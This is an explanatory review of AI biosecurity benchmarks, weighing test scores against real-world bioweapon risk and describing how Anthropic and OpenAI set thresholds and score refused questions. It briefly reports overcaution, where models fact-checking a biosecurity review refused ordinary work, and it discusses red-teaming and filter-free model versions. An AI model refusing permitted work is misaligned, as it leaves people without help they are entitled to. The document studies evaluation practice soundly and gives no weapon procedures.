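The example also shows why a pass can justify new precautions even though it is weak evidence of danger. A company whose earlier models had failed the easy test would have put the chance that each was dangerous at about 1%. For a model that passes, the chance is 11%, and nearly all of the difference comes from no longer having a failure as evidence of safety. Given how much harm a weapon could do, the company may well want stronger protections at 11%, even if it still thinks the model is probably harmless. Ho and Berg's defence of Anthropic follows this reasoning.

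### From a score to an attacker

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) draws on hundreds of papers and focuses on the gap between test scores and real-world risk. Stephen Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence.

A high score means a high risk only if the model actually has the knowledge the test is supposed to measure and would-be attackers lack that knowledge. The attackers must also be able to get it out of the model, notice when the model is wrong, and do the physical work.

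Few people now dispute that the models have the knowledge, even though contamination and answer shortcuts raise some scores. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, studied how much individual test tasks reveal about a model. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In a common version,

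P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models. A question is most informative about models that have an even chance of getting it right. For a model that gets it right 99% of the time, the same question is only about a twenty-fifth as informative.

In a study published by the research organisation RAND, Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks no longer provide any information about new models, but some hard tasks still do. Recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risk. This is evidence that the newest models have learned more than trivia, although it is still only a theory that those tasks are relevant to an attack.

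It is much less clear that missing knowledge is what stops attackers. The forum post *Propaganda or Science* calls for evidence that the information a model provides "is in fact a significant blocker". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no such evidence and judged that models at the time added little to what people could find online. Chan and colleagues describe two early studies with similar results. An OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a mild gain from GPT-4, which was not statistically significant, and a RAND exercise found that language models made no significant difference to how workable attack plans were.

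Those studies are old, and novices with mid-2025 models did far better than an internet-only group on questions chosen to be hard to look up. But the knowledge those questions test may not be what stops an attacker, who may give up for lack of a laboratory long before needing advice on a failed experiment. Li and colleagues reply that equipment and materials may become easier to get as laboratories automate and contract out more work, and that some kinds of knowledge help people obtain them. They also argue that knowledge of more dangerous agents raises the expected damage even if the other obstacles remain, which is true as long as an attacker has some chance of overcoming those obstacles.

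Getting the knowledge out of a model takes skill too. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people without some grounding in a subject cannot tell good advice from bad. Protocols written by AI can contain critical errors that a novice would not see. Novices in the computer study were overconfident, which partly supports her argument, but they still gained a great deal from the models, so poor judgement reduced the benefit without removing it.

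Refusals can also be an obstacle. They seem to have troubled few of the novices in the computer study. But when Turner used a group of Claude agents to check the facts in his review, he had to finish by hand because nearly every model he tried refused at some point.

### Hands-on skill, equipment and repeated testing

In the post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (February 2026), Turner writes that what matters is what a person can do at the laboratory bench "under real-world constraints". Sceptics believe most attempts would fail there, and their best evidence comes from history.

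Soviet scientists developed an anthrax weapon at an institute in Russia and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the Russian institute came to work with them, and they then needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions. These professionals had state funding and full written instructions, which is more than a chatbot's user would have.

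She concludes that tacit knowledge includes much more than tips that nobody has written down. Some of it is personal, and the people who have it may not know that they are doing anything special. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, because no single member knows all of it. Both kinds are hard to build up in a secret project, since its members have to avoid detection and often start with little expertise. She also objects that most assessments stop once someone has made a biological agent. Turning the agent into a weapon takes several further stages, which require different skills and can fail in different ways.

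Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue the opposite in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published in its final form in December 2025. They want safety testers to stop assuming that tacit knowledge protects us. By their definition, anything a model can explain in words is no longer tacit. They break technical work into "elements of success", such as getting materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that language models can describe these in words.

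Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no real scientific training and learned mostly from the internet. According to Turner's account of the paper, he got from the first plan to the attack by adapting what he read and working through unexpected problems. They claim that his chemistry was more complex than laboratory work with animal viruses. If so, a determined person could learn the virology in the same way, and a model that answers questions would make it easier.

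They also tested three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) in long dialogues about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and report that all three gave accurate guidance. These models are at least two generations behind those of 2026, and Llama 3.1 405B is open-weight.

Neither historical example is conclusive. The Soviet factory had to manufacture on an industrial scale, so a smaller project might avoid some of its problems. Breivik was chosen as an example because he succeeded, and his case does not show how many people tried something similar and gave up. He also worked with chemicals, which do not die or become contaminated as living material does. The dialogues show that models can give correct guidance when researchers ask the questions, but nobody followed the guidance in a laboratory. Under Brent and McKelvey's definition, a skill can stop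 being tacit when it is explained in words, yet still take the listener months to learn.

Participants in the 2025 laboratory trial had a high success rate in cell culture, which Hong and colleagues say challenges the assumption that this work depends on learning directly from a mentor. That weakens the sceptics' claim about individual techniques. But very few participants completed all the core tasks, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that putting the parts together is harder than doing any one of them.

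A separate objection concerns equipment. Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, but reply that many people already have access to one. That reply works for trained insiders, who need a model's help least, but much less well for the amateurs that company thresholds usually describe. Automation may eventually change this. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system of AI agents and a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. For now, people would still have to get access to such a robot.

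Sceptics also point out that a design on paper nearly always needs several rounds of testing. Recent progress has weakened this argument, but only for some tasks. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that about one in a thousand designs for proteins that bind to a chosen target worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025. Kaelber, who works on AI and virus engineering, still thinks nobody can make a virus without vital parts of the biology supply chain. The improvement in protein design also came largely from specialised software, whose abilities a chatbot's score on WMDP or VCT does not measure.

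### Troubleshooting as a dual-use skill

SecureBio's case for concern holds even if a model knows nothing secret. The methods in VCT are standard research techniques, and experiments fail in the same ways for people with good or bad intentions, so a model that can help a vaccine researcher fix a failed experiment can also help an attacker fix one. For this reason, AI Frontiers calls the scores a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability in its commentary on the test.

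The commentary also argues that the chance of a deliberate release would grow by orders of magnitude if hundreds of millions of people could get a virologist's skills from a chatbot. Its reasoning is that top programmes have produced a few hundred virologists, and few people with such skills have wanted to cause a pandemic. A tiny share of a very large group can still be several people. But the argument treats access to a model as equivalent to a virologist's skills, and the laboratory trial showed how different the two are.

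The commentary is more persuasive on timing. Developers need months to decide which questions a model should refuse, collect training examples, and build and test filters. If they wait for proof of danger, the model may be in public use that whole time. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* adds that biological capabilities have less clear thresholds than hacking abilities and are harder to observe and measure. A developer may therefore get no obvious warning before a model becomes dangerous, and the consequences could spread much further than those of a cyberattack.

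SecureBio says in its *2025 in Review* that it "remains an open question" how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk. SecureBio does not claim that its scores measure that risk.

### Estimates of the risk itself

A model's test score and the risk it poses can change at very different rates. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety tests, notes that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm it causes. Similarly, doubling a model's VCT score need not double the chance of an attack. Estimating how much the chance changes requires modeling everything else that has to happen for an attack to occur.

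Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a risk model for attacks by individuals or very small groups that cause an epidemic. The model has six inputs: the number of people of a given type, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, how often the authorities or other obstacles would stop them, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. He estimates the current risk of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year.

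He then supposes that AI raises the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who can make a virus as complex as influenza from about 1% to 11%, that somewhat more of them try, and that AI also helps attackers plan. The estimated risk rises sevenfold, to about 1% a year. That is a serious increase, but much smaller than the orders of magnitude in the AI Frontiers commentary. The estimate is also very uncertain. His 90% range for the current risk runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a 70-fold spread, so the uncertainty about the current risk is larger than the estimated effect of AI. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower median estimates, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

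Righetti's scenario starts from the result of a laboratory trial, but Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, also asked about a written test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the answers of 46 experts. Their median estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3% for 2028, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on VCT. Most participants did not expect a model to do that until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done so by April 2025.

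If the experts meant what they said, their estimates should then have risen about fivefold, but a later survey by the same institute suggests that they did not. Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 experts and forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The two groups were different, and some people in the second may not have known about o3's result. The second survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which if anything should have raised the figure. People apparently find a high score more alarming when it is hypothetical than after a model has achieved it, so estimates of what a future score would mean deserve considerable caution.

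### Evidence that would move each side

Most of the same 77 people had expected the 2025 laboratory trial to show a large benefit from models. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the null result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial was small and tested older models, so it should not have changed their estimates much more than that.

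They also said the median risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found that 25% of people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of people without models. But they expected only 7% of the group with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

A high score might not persuade a sceptic such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who wants evidence about the whole process. She would learn more from a trial in which people, unlike participants in the 2025 trial, had to get their own materials and use the product of each task in the next, working only with harmless organisms. She also asks researchers to watch how working scientists use AI in real experiments, including which problems they meet and how they solve them. If scientists regularly got unfamiliar techniques to work with a model's help and without a colleague's, that would count against her view that such skills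 pass only from person to person.

People who are more worried should change their minds if a large trial of current models, with safeguards off, again found little benefit. It would have to include people with some biological training, since Brent and McKelvey complain that existing tests overlook how much models may help those who already have skills. Chan and colleagues similarly want separate results for different kinds of user, because a lone attacker may gain information but lack the skill to use it, while an organised group can divide the work among members with different skills. If people received accurate, complete guidance and still failed, that would be especially strong evidence, because it would show that putting a skill into words is not enough to pass it on.

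Even a good trial can be wrong in either direction. Ho and Berg warn that it may overstate uplift if the tasks are too easy or the researchers provide equipment that an attacker would have to find. It may understate uplift because an attacker could be more determined than a paid volunteer and keep trying for much longer than eight weeks.

Trials also go out of date quickly. Ho and Berg suggest running one at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, but a large study costs millions. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) describes a cheaper proposal called "correlates of uplift". During a trial, researchers would record how people used the model and where they failed, then match those failures to tasks in existing tests. They could run the matched tasks on each new model and estimate its uplift from the scores. For example, if many participants failed because the model gave them a wrong DNA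 sequence, a later model's score on sequence tasks could help researchers predict whether its users would fail too.

The method would work only if people kept failing for the same reasons. If a newer model stopped making sequence errors, its users might then fail at the next step, which the matched tasks did not cover. Researchers would still need an occasional new trial to check the estimates. It would have to be large, because too few people completed the core tasks in 2025 to show which test scores correlate with success.

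## Anthropic's use of the scores, from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5.5

Developers have to choose a new model's safeguards before its release, and before anyone has run a large trial with it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which has stricter protections than its earlier models had. Test scores were central to that decision. By July 2026, the biological scores had much less influence on Anthropic's decisions, and it relied mainly on expert judgement and comparisons between its own models.

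### The decision on Claude Opus 4

ASL-3 consists of deployment measures that make it harder for users to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and security controls that make it harder to steal the model's parameters. Under the policy at the time, described in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, a model needed a higher level of protection if it had reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one.

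Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's previous leading model, had not needed ASL-3 protections. Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, so Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for them. In its report on the protections, Anthropic states that it had not determined whether Opus 4 required them. It later described the concern as possible uplift to people with a basic scientific or technical background.

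Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made the same point in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". TIME adds that the company could lower the protections if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

Anthropic based its finding on human trials on planning to acquire a biological weapon, red-teaming by experts, and automated tests. The automated tests included long-form virology tasks, the Virology Capabilities Test, questions about biological weapons, LAB-Bench and SecureBio's DNA screening test. High scores on such tests could do little more than remove a reason to think Opus 4 was harmless, but the policy required nothing more.

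### The two current thresholds

In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic sets out its two current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons and use them to cause catastrophic damage.

A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team developing a novel weapon could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The model would have to fill that role from designing the agent through deploying it.

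Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, though it acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold. For Opus 5, it reasons that the model is broadly more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it already treated as having these capabilities. The protections for such models include real-time filters, controls on who is exempt from them, payments to people who report ways around them, and security against theft. Anthropic believes these protections make the risk of catastrophe low but "still not negligible".

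Anthropic says that once such protections are in place, it matters less exactly whether a model has crossed the threshold. This is reasonable up to a point, since a score is useful for a decision only if some possible score would change that decision. Opus 5 would have had the same CB-1 protections whether it scored 40% or 80% on the Virology Capabilities Test.

Anthropic now gives little weight to a high virology score, as its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, shows. Sonnet 5 scored 45%, about twice the experts' average. Anthropic still thinks, with some uncertainty, that the model would give only limited help to attackers who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

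The definition of CB-2 has changed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, his review of the May 2026 system card, notes that the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers with novel weapons. The new wording requires a model to stand in for scarce experts, which is a strictly harder condition to meet. Mowshowitz calls this a weakening of the policy and objects that it treats the lack of such experts as the only obstacle that counts. Anthropic described the change as a clarification in the system card but as a revision in the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists the updated threshold among the changes to the policy.

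The change may have affected the result for the next model. In June 2026, less than two weeks after the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed it below CB-2. Under the old wording, that help might have crossed the threshold if it extended to novel weapons. One advantage of the new wording is that experts can say whether a model could do their job, whereas nobody has defined how much help is "significant".

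### Passed marks in the July 2026 card

Anthropic sets a mark for each automated biology test and calls a score that reaches it notable. In the July card, the mark for the Virology Capabilities Test is still the experts' average of 0.221. OpenAI's o3 had scored nearly twice that fifteen months earlier. Reaching the mark has no consequence for a model that Anthropic already treats as having CB-1 capabilities, and Anthropic does not use the test for CB-2.

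Anthropic treats passed thresholds differently elsewhere in the same card. It used to report results on a set of automated AI-research tasks to rule out the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI development. Opus 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two of these tasks, so Anthropic says the set "no longer provides evidence" that the model falls short of the risk threshold, and reports the results only for comparison. It also dropped CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, because the best models can reach or nearly reach the maximum score.

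| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221 | 0.59 | Notable |
| Long-form virology, two tasks | 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 | Notable |
| DNA screening | All ten pathogens | Seven | Below the lower level of concern |
| AI research: speeding up code | 300 times faster | 449 times faster | Comparison only |
| AI research: writing a compiler | 90% | 80.9% | Comparison only |
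| AI research: forecasting | Error below 5.3 | 5.68 | Comparison only |
| CyberGym | | | Dropped as saturated |

The forecasting result shows why Anthropic was right to stop relying on the AI-research set. Opus 5 failed a task that Claude Opus 4.7, an older and generally weaker model, passed with an error of 4.78. A failure on a rule-out test is usually reassuring, but one failure among many passes is more likely to reflect an unlucky approach to the task than a real limit on what the model can do.

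The virology test, unlike CyberGym, can still show large differences between models, but its mark for a "notable" score has become useless. Anthropic could say so as plainly as it does for the AI-research tasks. Otherwise, readers may assume that a "notable" score triggered some action.

Another flaw is that a model could reach the high level of concern on the DNA screening test without reaching the low one. Anthropic defines the low level as producing viable designs that get past at least one screening method for all ten pathogens, and the high level as getting past every method for at least one pathogen.

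Anthropic has also shown how a developer can renew a test that no longer distinguishes between models. In one AI-research task, a model must speed up the training of a language model. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 achieved almost the same average speed-up, about 70 times. Anthropic then introduced a harder version that starts from already optimised code, on which Opus 5 achieved a speed-up of 14.2 times, compared with 8.4 times for Mythos 5. By contrast, all three sets of tests for known biological weapons in the July card came from earlier cards, essentially unchanged.

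### Expert testing and comparisons between models

People still tested the models extensively in late 2025 and early 2026. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic supplemented the automated tests with an uplift trial and red-teaming by experts and by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic reported two uplift trials and both kinds of red-teaming.

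As Anthropic released models more often, it began to judge some of them by comparing them with earlier models. In May 2026, it concluded that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic skips human uplift trials for models weaker than one it has already assessed, because the trials take a great deal of effort and are unlikely to change the assessment.

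For Opus 5, this reasoning was close to circular. Anthropic skipped human testing because it judged that the model did not exceed Mythos 5, although the automated scores did not show Opus 5 to be weaker. The evidence that it was weaker came from Anthropic's own observations of how the model worked, such as in the protein-design campaigns, and human testing might have been the best way to check those observations.

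Anthropic gives reasons for trusting these observations over the scores. Its automated tests cover limited tasks, and it sets them up carefully to draw out a model's best performance. Real research is messier, and even experts with long experience of language models struggle to get the full benefit from them. High scores may therefore overstate a model's practical value. Anthropic adds that the tests could miss a danger if a model sped up biological research through general improvements that no single task measures.

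Safeguards now depend on these comparisons too. Anthropic releases its most capable models in two forms. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, asks why Fable needs stronger biological filters than Opus 5 when their virology scores are similar. Anthropic would presumably answer that Opus 5 is worse at long projects.

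In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests. It placed Opus 5.5 below the CB-2 threshold because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below it. Anthropic still gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable.

Comparing each new model with the last can miss gradual change, because several modest improvements can add up to a large one without any single comparison showing a worrying increase. A developer therefore needs some tests whose results it can judge without reference to an earlier model.

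Anthropic has since run one exercise that comes closer to this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Participants used the model on a research scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders marked their reports. Sixteen people worked on each scenario. Thirteen in the bacteriophage group and 14 in the rare earths group said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

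The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. Their estimate for Opus 5.5 had been 8.4 days. Sixteen hours is about two working days, so Mythos 5.2 would have made the participants roughly seven times faster. But this figure depends on the graders' estimate, because no group did the same tasks without the model. No report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

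That combination would help a research team a good deal without replacing its leading specialist, so it supports Anthropic's decision to place the model below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but says Anthropic should specify what higher numbers would have crossed the threshold. If the next model saves 30 working days and scores 4 for feasibility, outsiders will not know whether that is enough to cross it.

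### What outsiders can check

Another group can at least partly check a published test score by running the same test, but an expert's impression of a model is much harder to check. This difference matters more as the findings become less certain. Anthropic described its judgement that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 as much less clear than for earlier models, and it reached the same finding for Mythos 5.1 with some uncertainty.

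In 2025, Anthropic acted as if Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold because it was unsure whether the model had. It did not do the same in 2026, when it was unsure whether either Mythos model had crossed the higher threshold. The doubt still had practical effects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has extra biological safeguards and that organisations have to apply for access to Mythos for biomedical research. But "not CB-2" now means that Anthropic thinks a model probably lacks the capability, not that it has ruled the capability out.

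In the ratings behind the Mythos 5.1 finding, most reviewers thought the model could do most steps but left narrow gaps, according to the forum post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. A few rated it as highly as a knowledgeable specialist. None considered it a world-leading expert, which is reassuring because CB-2 is about replacing one.

Another forum post, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but objects that the finding depends too much on subjective work by a few experts. There may have been fewer than ten in all, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If one in five qualified experts would have found a dangerous ability, a panel of three would miss it about half the time, and a panel of ten about 11% of the time.

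The reviewers also doubt one of the automated results. In Dyno Therapeutics' RNA task, people had two to three hours and the model had a million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes), about $50 at Fable 5.1's price. Based on wages of $150 to $250 an hour, the reviewers estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Money is a crude measure of effort, since a model writes and runs code much faster than a person. But the best human score on this task is one of the few thresholds that can still rule anything out, so it matters whether the model had enough resources to reach it. Anthropic could address the doubt by publishing scores at several budgets, as the reviewers suggest.

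Their main recommendation is outside assessment. Anthropic gave a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to other organisations to assess risks such as autonomous behaviour, but disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological risks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and the AI-testing research organisation METR. In the summary of that model's card, Anthropic cites external testing to support its finding on AI research but mentions none for its finding on biology.

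Some details of biological testing have to stay private because they could help an attacker, but an assessor can examine them in confidence. SecureBio has already published such an assessment of one of Anthropic's risk reports, and the reviewers want the same for major model releases. An assessor who had seen the private details could tell the public how many experts took part, how far they disagreed and whether the evidence supports the finding, without revealing what the experts asked the model.

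## OpenAI's use of the scores, up to GPT-6 Astra

Two months after Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4, OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run code. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had no proof that its model was dangerous. OpenAI still openly relies on test scores. It sets a threshold for each biology test and reports how many tests a model has passed, so the outcome depends on which tests OpenAI keeps and how it scores questions a model refuses to answer.

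### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of biological and chemical capability. A model is High if it can give novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. The two levels correspond roughly to Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2.

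OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards during development, and under the framework it must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

Each automated test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a level. Passing it is not conclusive, because an internal group of OpenAI leaders weighs the scores with other evidence and can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials, before it makes a recommendation. OpenAI also uses biological tests as indicators for chemical weapons, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. None of the eight tests it now uses for the two levels is about chemical weapons.

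The definition of High does not specify what share of novices a model must enable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, complains that it could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. The tests cannot provide this figure, because no novices take part in them.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach High. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) treats ChatGPT Agent as High but states that OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

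The scores alone would hardly have justified the decision. On a 350-question virology test from SecureBio, every model OpenAI listed beat the experts' average of 40%, including the much older GPT-4o. On the open-answer version of ProtocolQA, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. The third test was a set of multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge, which OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous biological agents. No model reached the threshold of 80%, but all beat 63%, the 80th percentile of experts with PhDs.

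Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields a good deal, but it made errors that could delay a moderately experienced person by months.

OpenAI based its decision on the trend. Its earlier models were already close to High, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level. OpenAI later treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High too, and in July 2026 it extended the label to the smaller and faster GPT-5.6 models.

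### Three ways to score a refusal

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some biological questions or answer them only in part. A hypothetical model might refuse 35 of 100 questions and get 40 of the other 65 right.

| Refusal correction | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as failures | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Refusals are left out | 40 / 65 | about 62% |
| Refusals count as successes | (40 + 35) / 100 | 75% |

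The model would fall below a 50% threshold under the first rule and exceed it under the other two. If it had answered every question, it would have scored between 40% and 75%. The middle figure is accurate only if the refused questions are as easy for the model as the ones it answered.

OpenAI reports both the uncorrected score and a score that counts refusals as successes, which it calls a conservative upper bound. SecureBio excludes refusals. Anthropic partly avoids choosing how to count refusals by also testing a version of each model with its safeguards removed.

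Counting refusals as successes makes sense for a rule-out test, because if a model still falls short, refusals can't be the reason. But the rule is a poor way to compare models, because it makes a more cautious model look more capable. If further safety training made the invented model refuse 50 questions, and it still got 62% of the others right, then without learning anything its score would rise from 75% to 81%.

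All three rules fail when a model refuses an entire task. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a DNA-screening task that GPT-5.6 Sol refused outright. Depending on the rule, the model would get 0%, no score or 100%. A "railfree" version, without content filters or trained refusals, attempted the same task and set a new record.

### Astra's scores on the High tests

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and treated it as High. The table gives its results on the four tests for that level. The column with refusals left out is calculated from the other two scores.

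| Test | Threshold | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 60% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open answers | 54% | 41.4% | 43% | 45.4% |
| Gryphon questions | 80% | 63.3% | 86% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests. The correction for refusals changes the result only on the Gryphon questions. If refusals counted as failures, Astra would have passed two tests instead of three.

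The thresholds are not equally strict. Three are at least roughly the 80th percentile of scores among the experts who took the test. The Gryphon threshold is the score the experts would have received as a group if their most common answer to each question had counted as the group's answer. If OpenAI had used the 80th percentile for Gryphon too, the threshold would have been 63%, and Astra would have matched it even without any correction.

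Astra's one failure, on ProtocolQA, also offers limited reassurance. Its score of 41.4% is about level with the median expert in the 2025 card. The High level concerns help for novices, and a novice could learn a lot from an ordinary scientist with a PhD. Four out of five such scientists would miss the threshold, so missing it doesn't seem enough to rule out that kind of help.

Some of Astra's corrected scores were much higher than those of earlier models. OpenAI attributes this mostly to safety training, which made Astra refuse more often. The uncorrected scores are consistent with this explanation. In July, OpenAI had reported 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the virology test, 43.5% on ProtocolQA and 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench, all within about two points of Astra's uncorrected scores.

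But equal uncorrected scores do not prove equal knowledge. Astra refused about 15% of the questions in TroubleshootingBench. If Sol refused very few and got 48% right, then Astra was right more often on the questions it answered. Either Astra knows more, or it refused questions it would have got wrong.

Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse could settle this. OpenAI's framework calls for tests on a version with a negligible rate of refusals, and the company used one for ChatGPT agent. For Astra, OpenAI reports results from such a version on the tests for the Critical level, but it relied on the correction for the High tests.

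SecureBio's own tests of Astra, which excluded refusals, gave mixed results. Astra scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio had measured. On World Class Biology it scored 61.6%, compared with 67.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI later lowered Astra's World Class Biology score to 59.2% because Astra could search the web during the test and the other models could not. The test is so short that even the wider gap of 8.4 points could be due to chance.

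### The same model with fewer refusals

At the end of October, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. Infobae reports that it has the same parameters as Astra, with no extra training, but refuses less. Comparing its scores with Astra's would therefore provide an unplanned check on the corrections for refusals.

The Gryphon set has 60 questions, and for each one OpenAI took the model's most common answer in 32 attempts. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

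| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | As failures | Left out | As successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 38 | 6 | 16 | 63.3% | 86% | 90.0% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 47 | 9 | 4 | 78.3% | 84% | 85.0% |

Rosalind answered 12 more questions than Astra, with nine more right answers and three more wrong ones. If its other answers were the same as Astra's, it got three-quarters of the extra questions right. Counting Astra's refusals as failures assumes it would have got none of those questions right, and counting them as successes assumes it would have got them all right. Astra's 63.3% is therefore probably much too low, and its 90.0% is probably several points too high.

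Leaving refusals out gave the most consistent result, with the models' scores two points apart. This is a single comparison on 60 questions, of which Astra refused only about a quarter. Leaving them out is much less reliable when a model refuses most of a test, as Claude Opus 4 did on SecureBio's Human Pathogen test.

### Tests for the Critical level

OpenAI kept one of its three older tests for the Critical level and added three new ones based on unpublished laboratory data. All four require a model to predict experimental results. The organisms and proteins are harmless or unable to spread, so the tests are proxies for designing something dangerous.

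| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Version that does not refuse | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of altered virus shells | 0.600 | 0.528 | | 0.529 |
| Effect of changes to SHP2, a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | |

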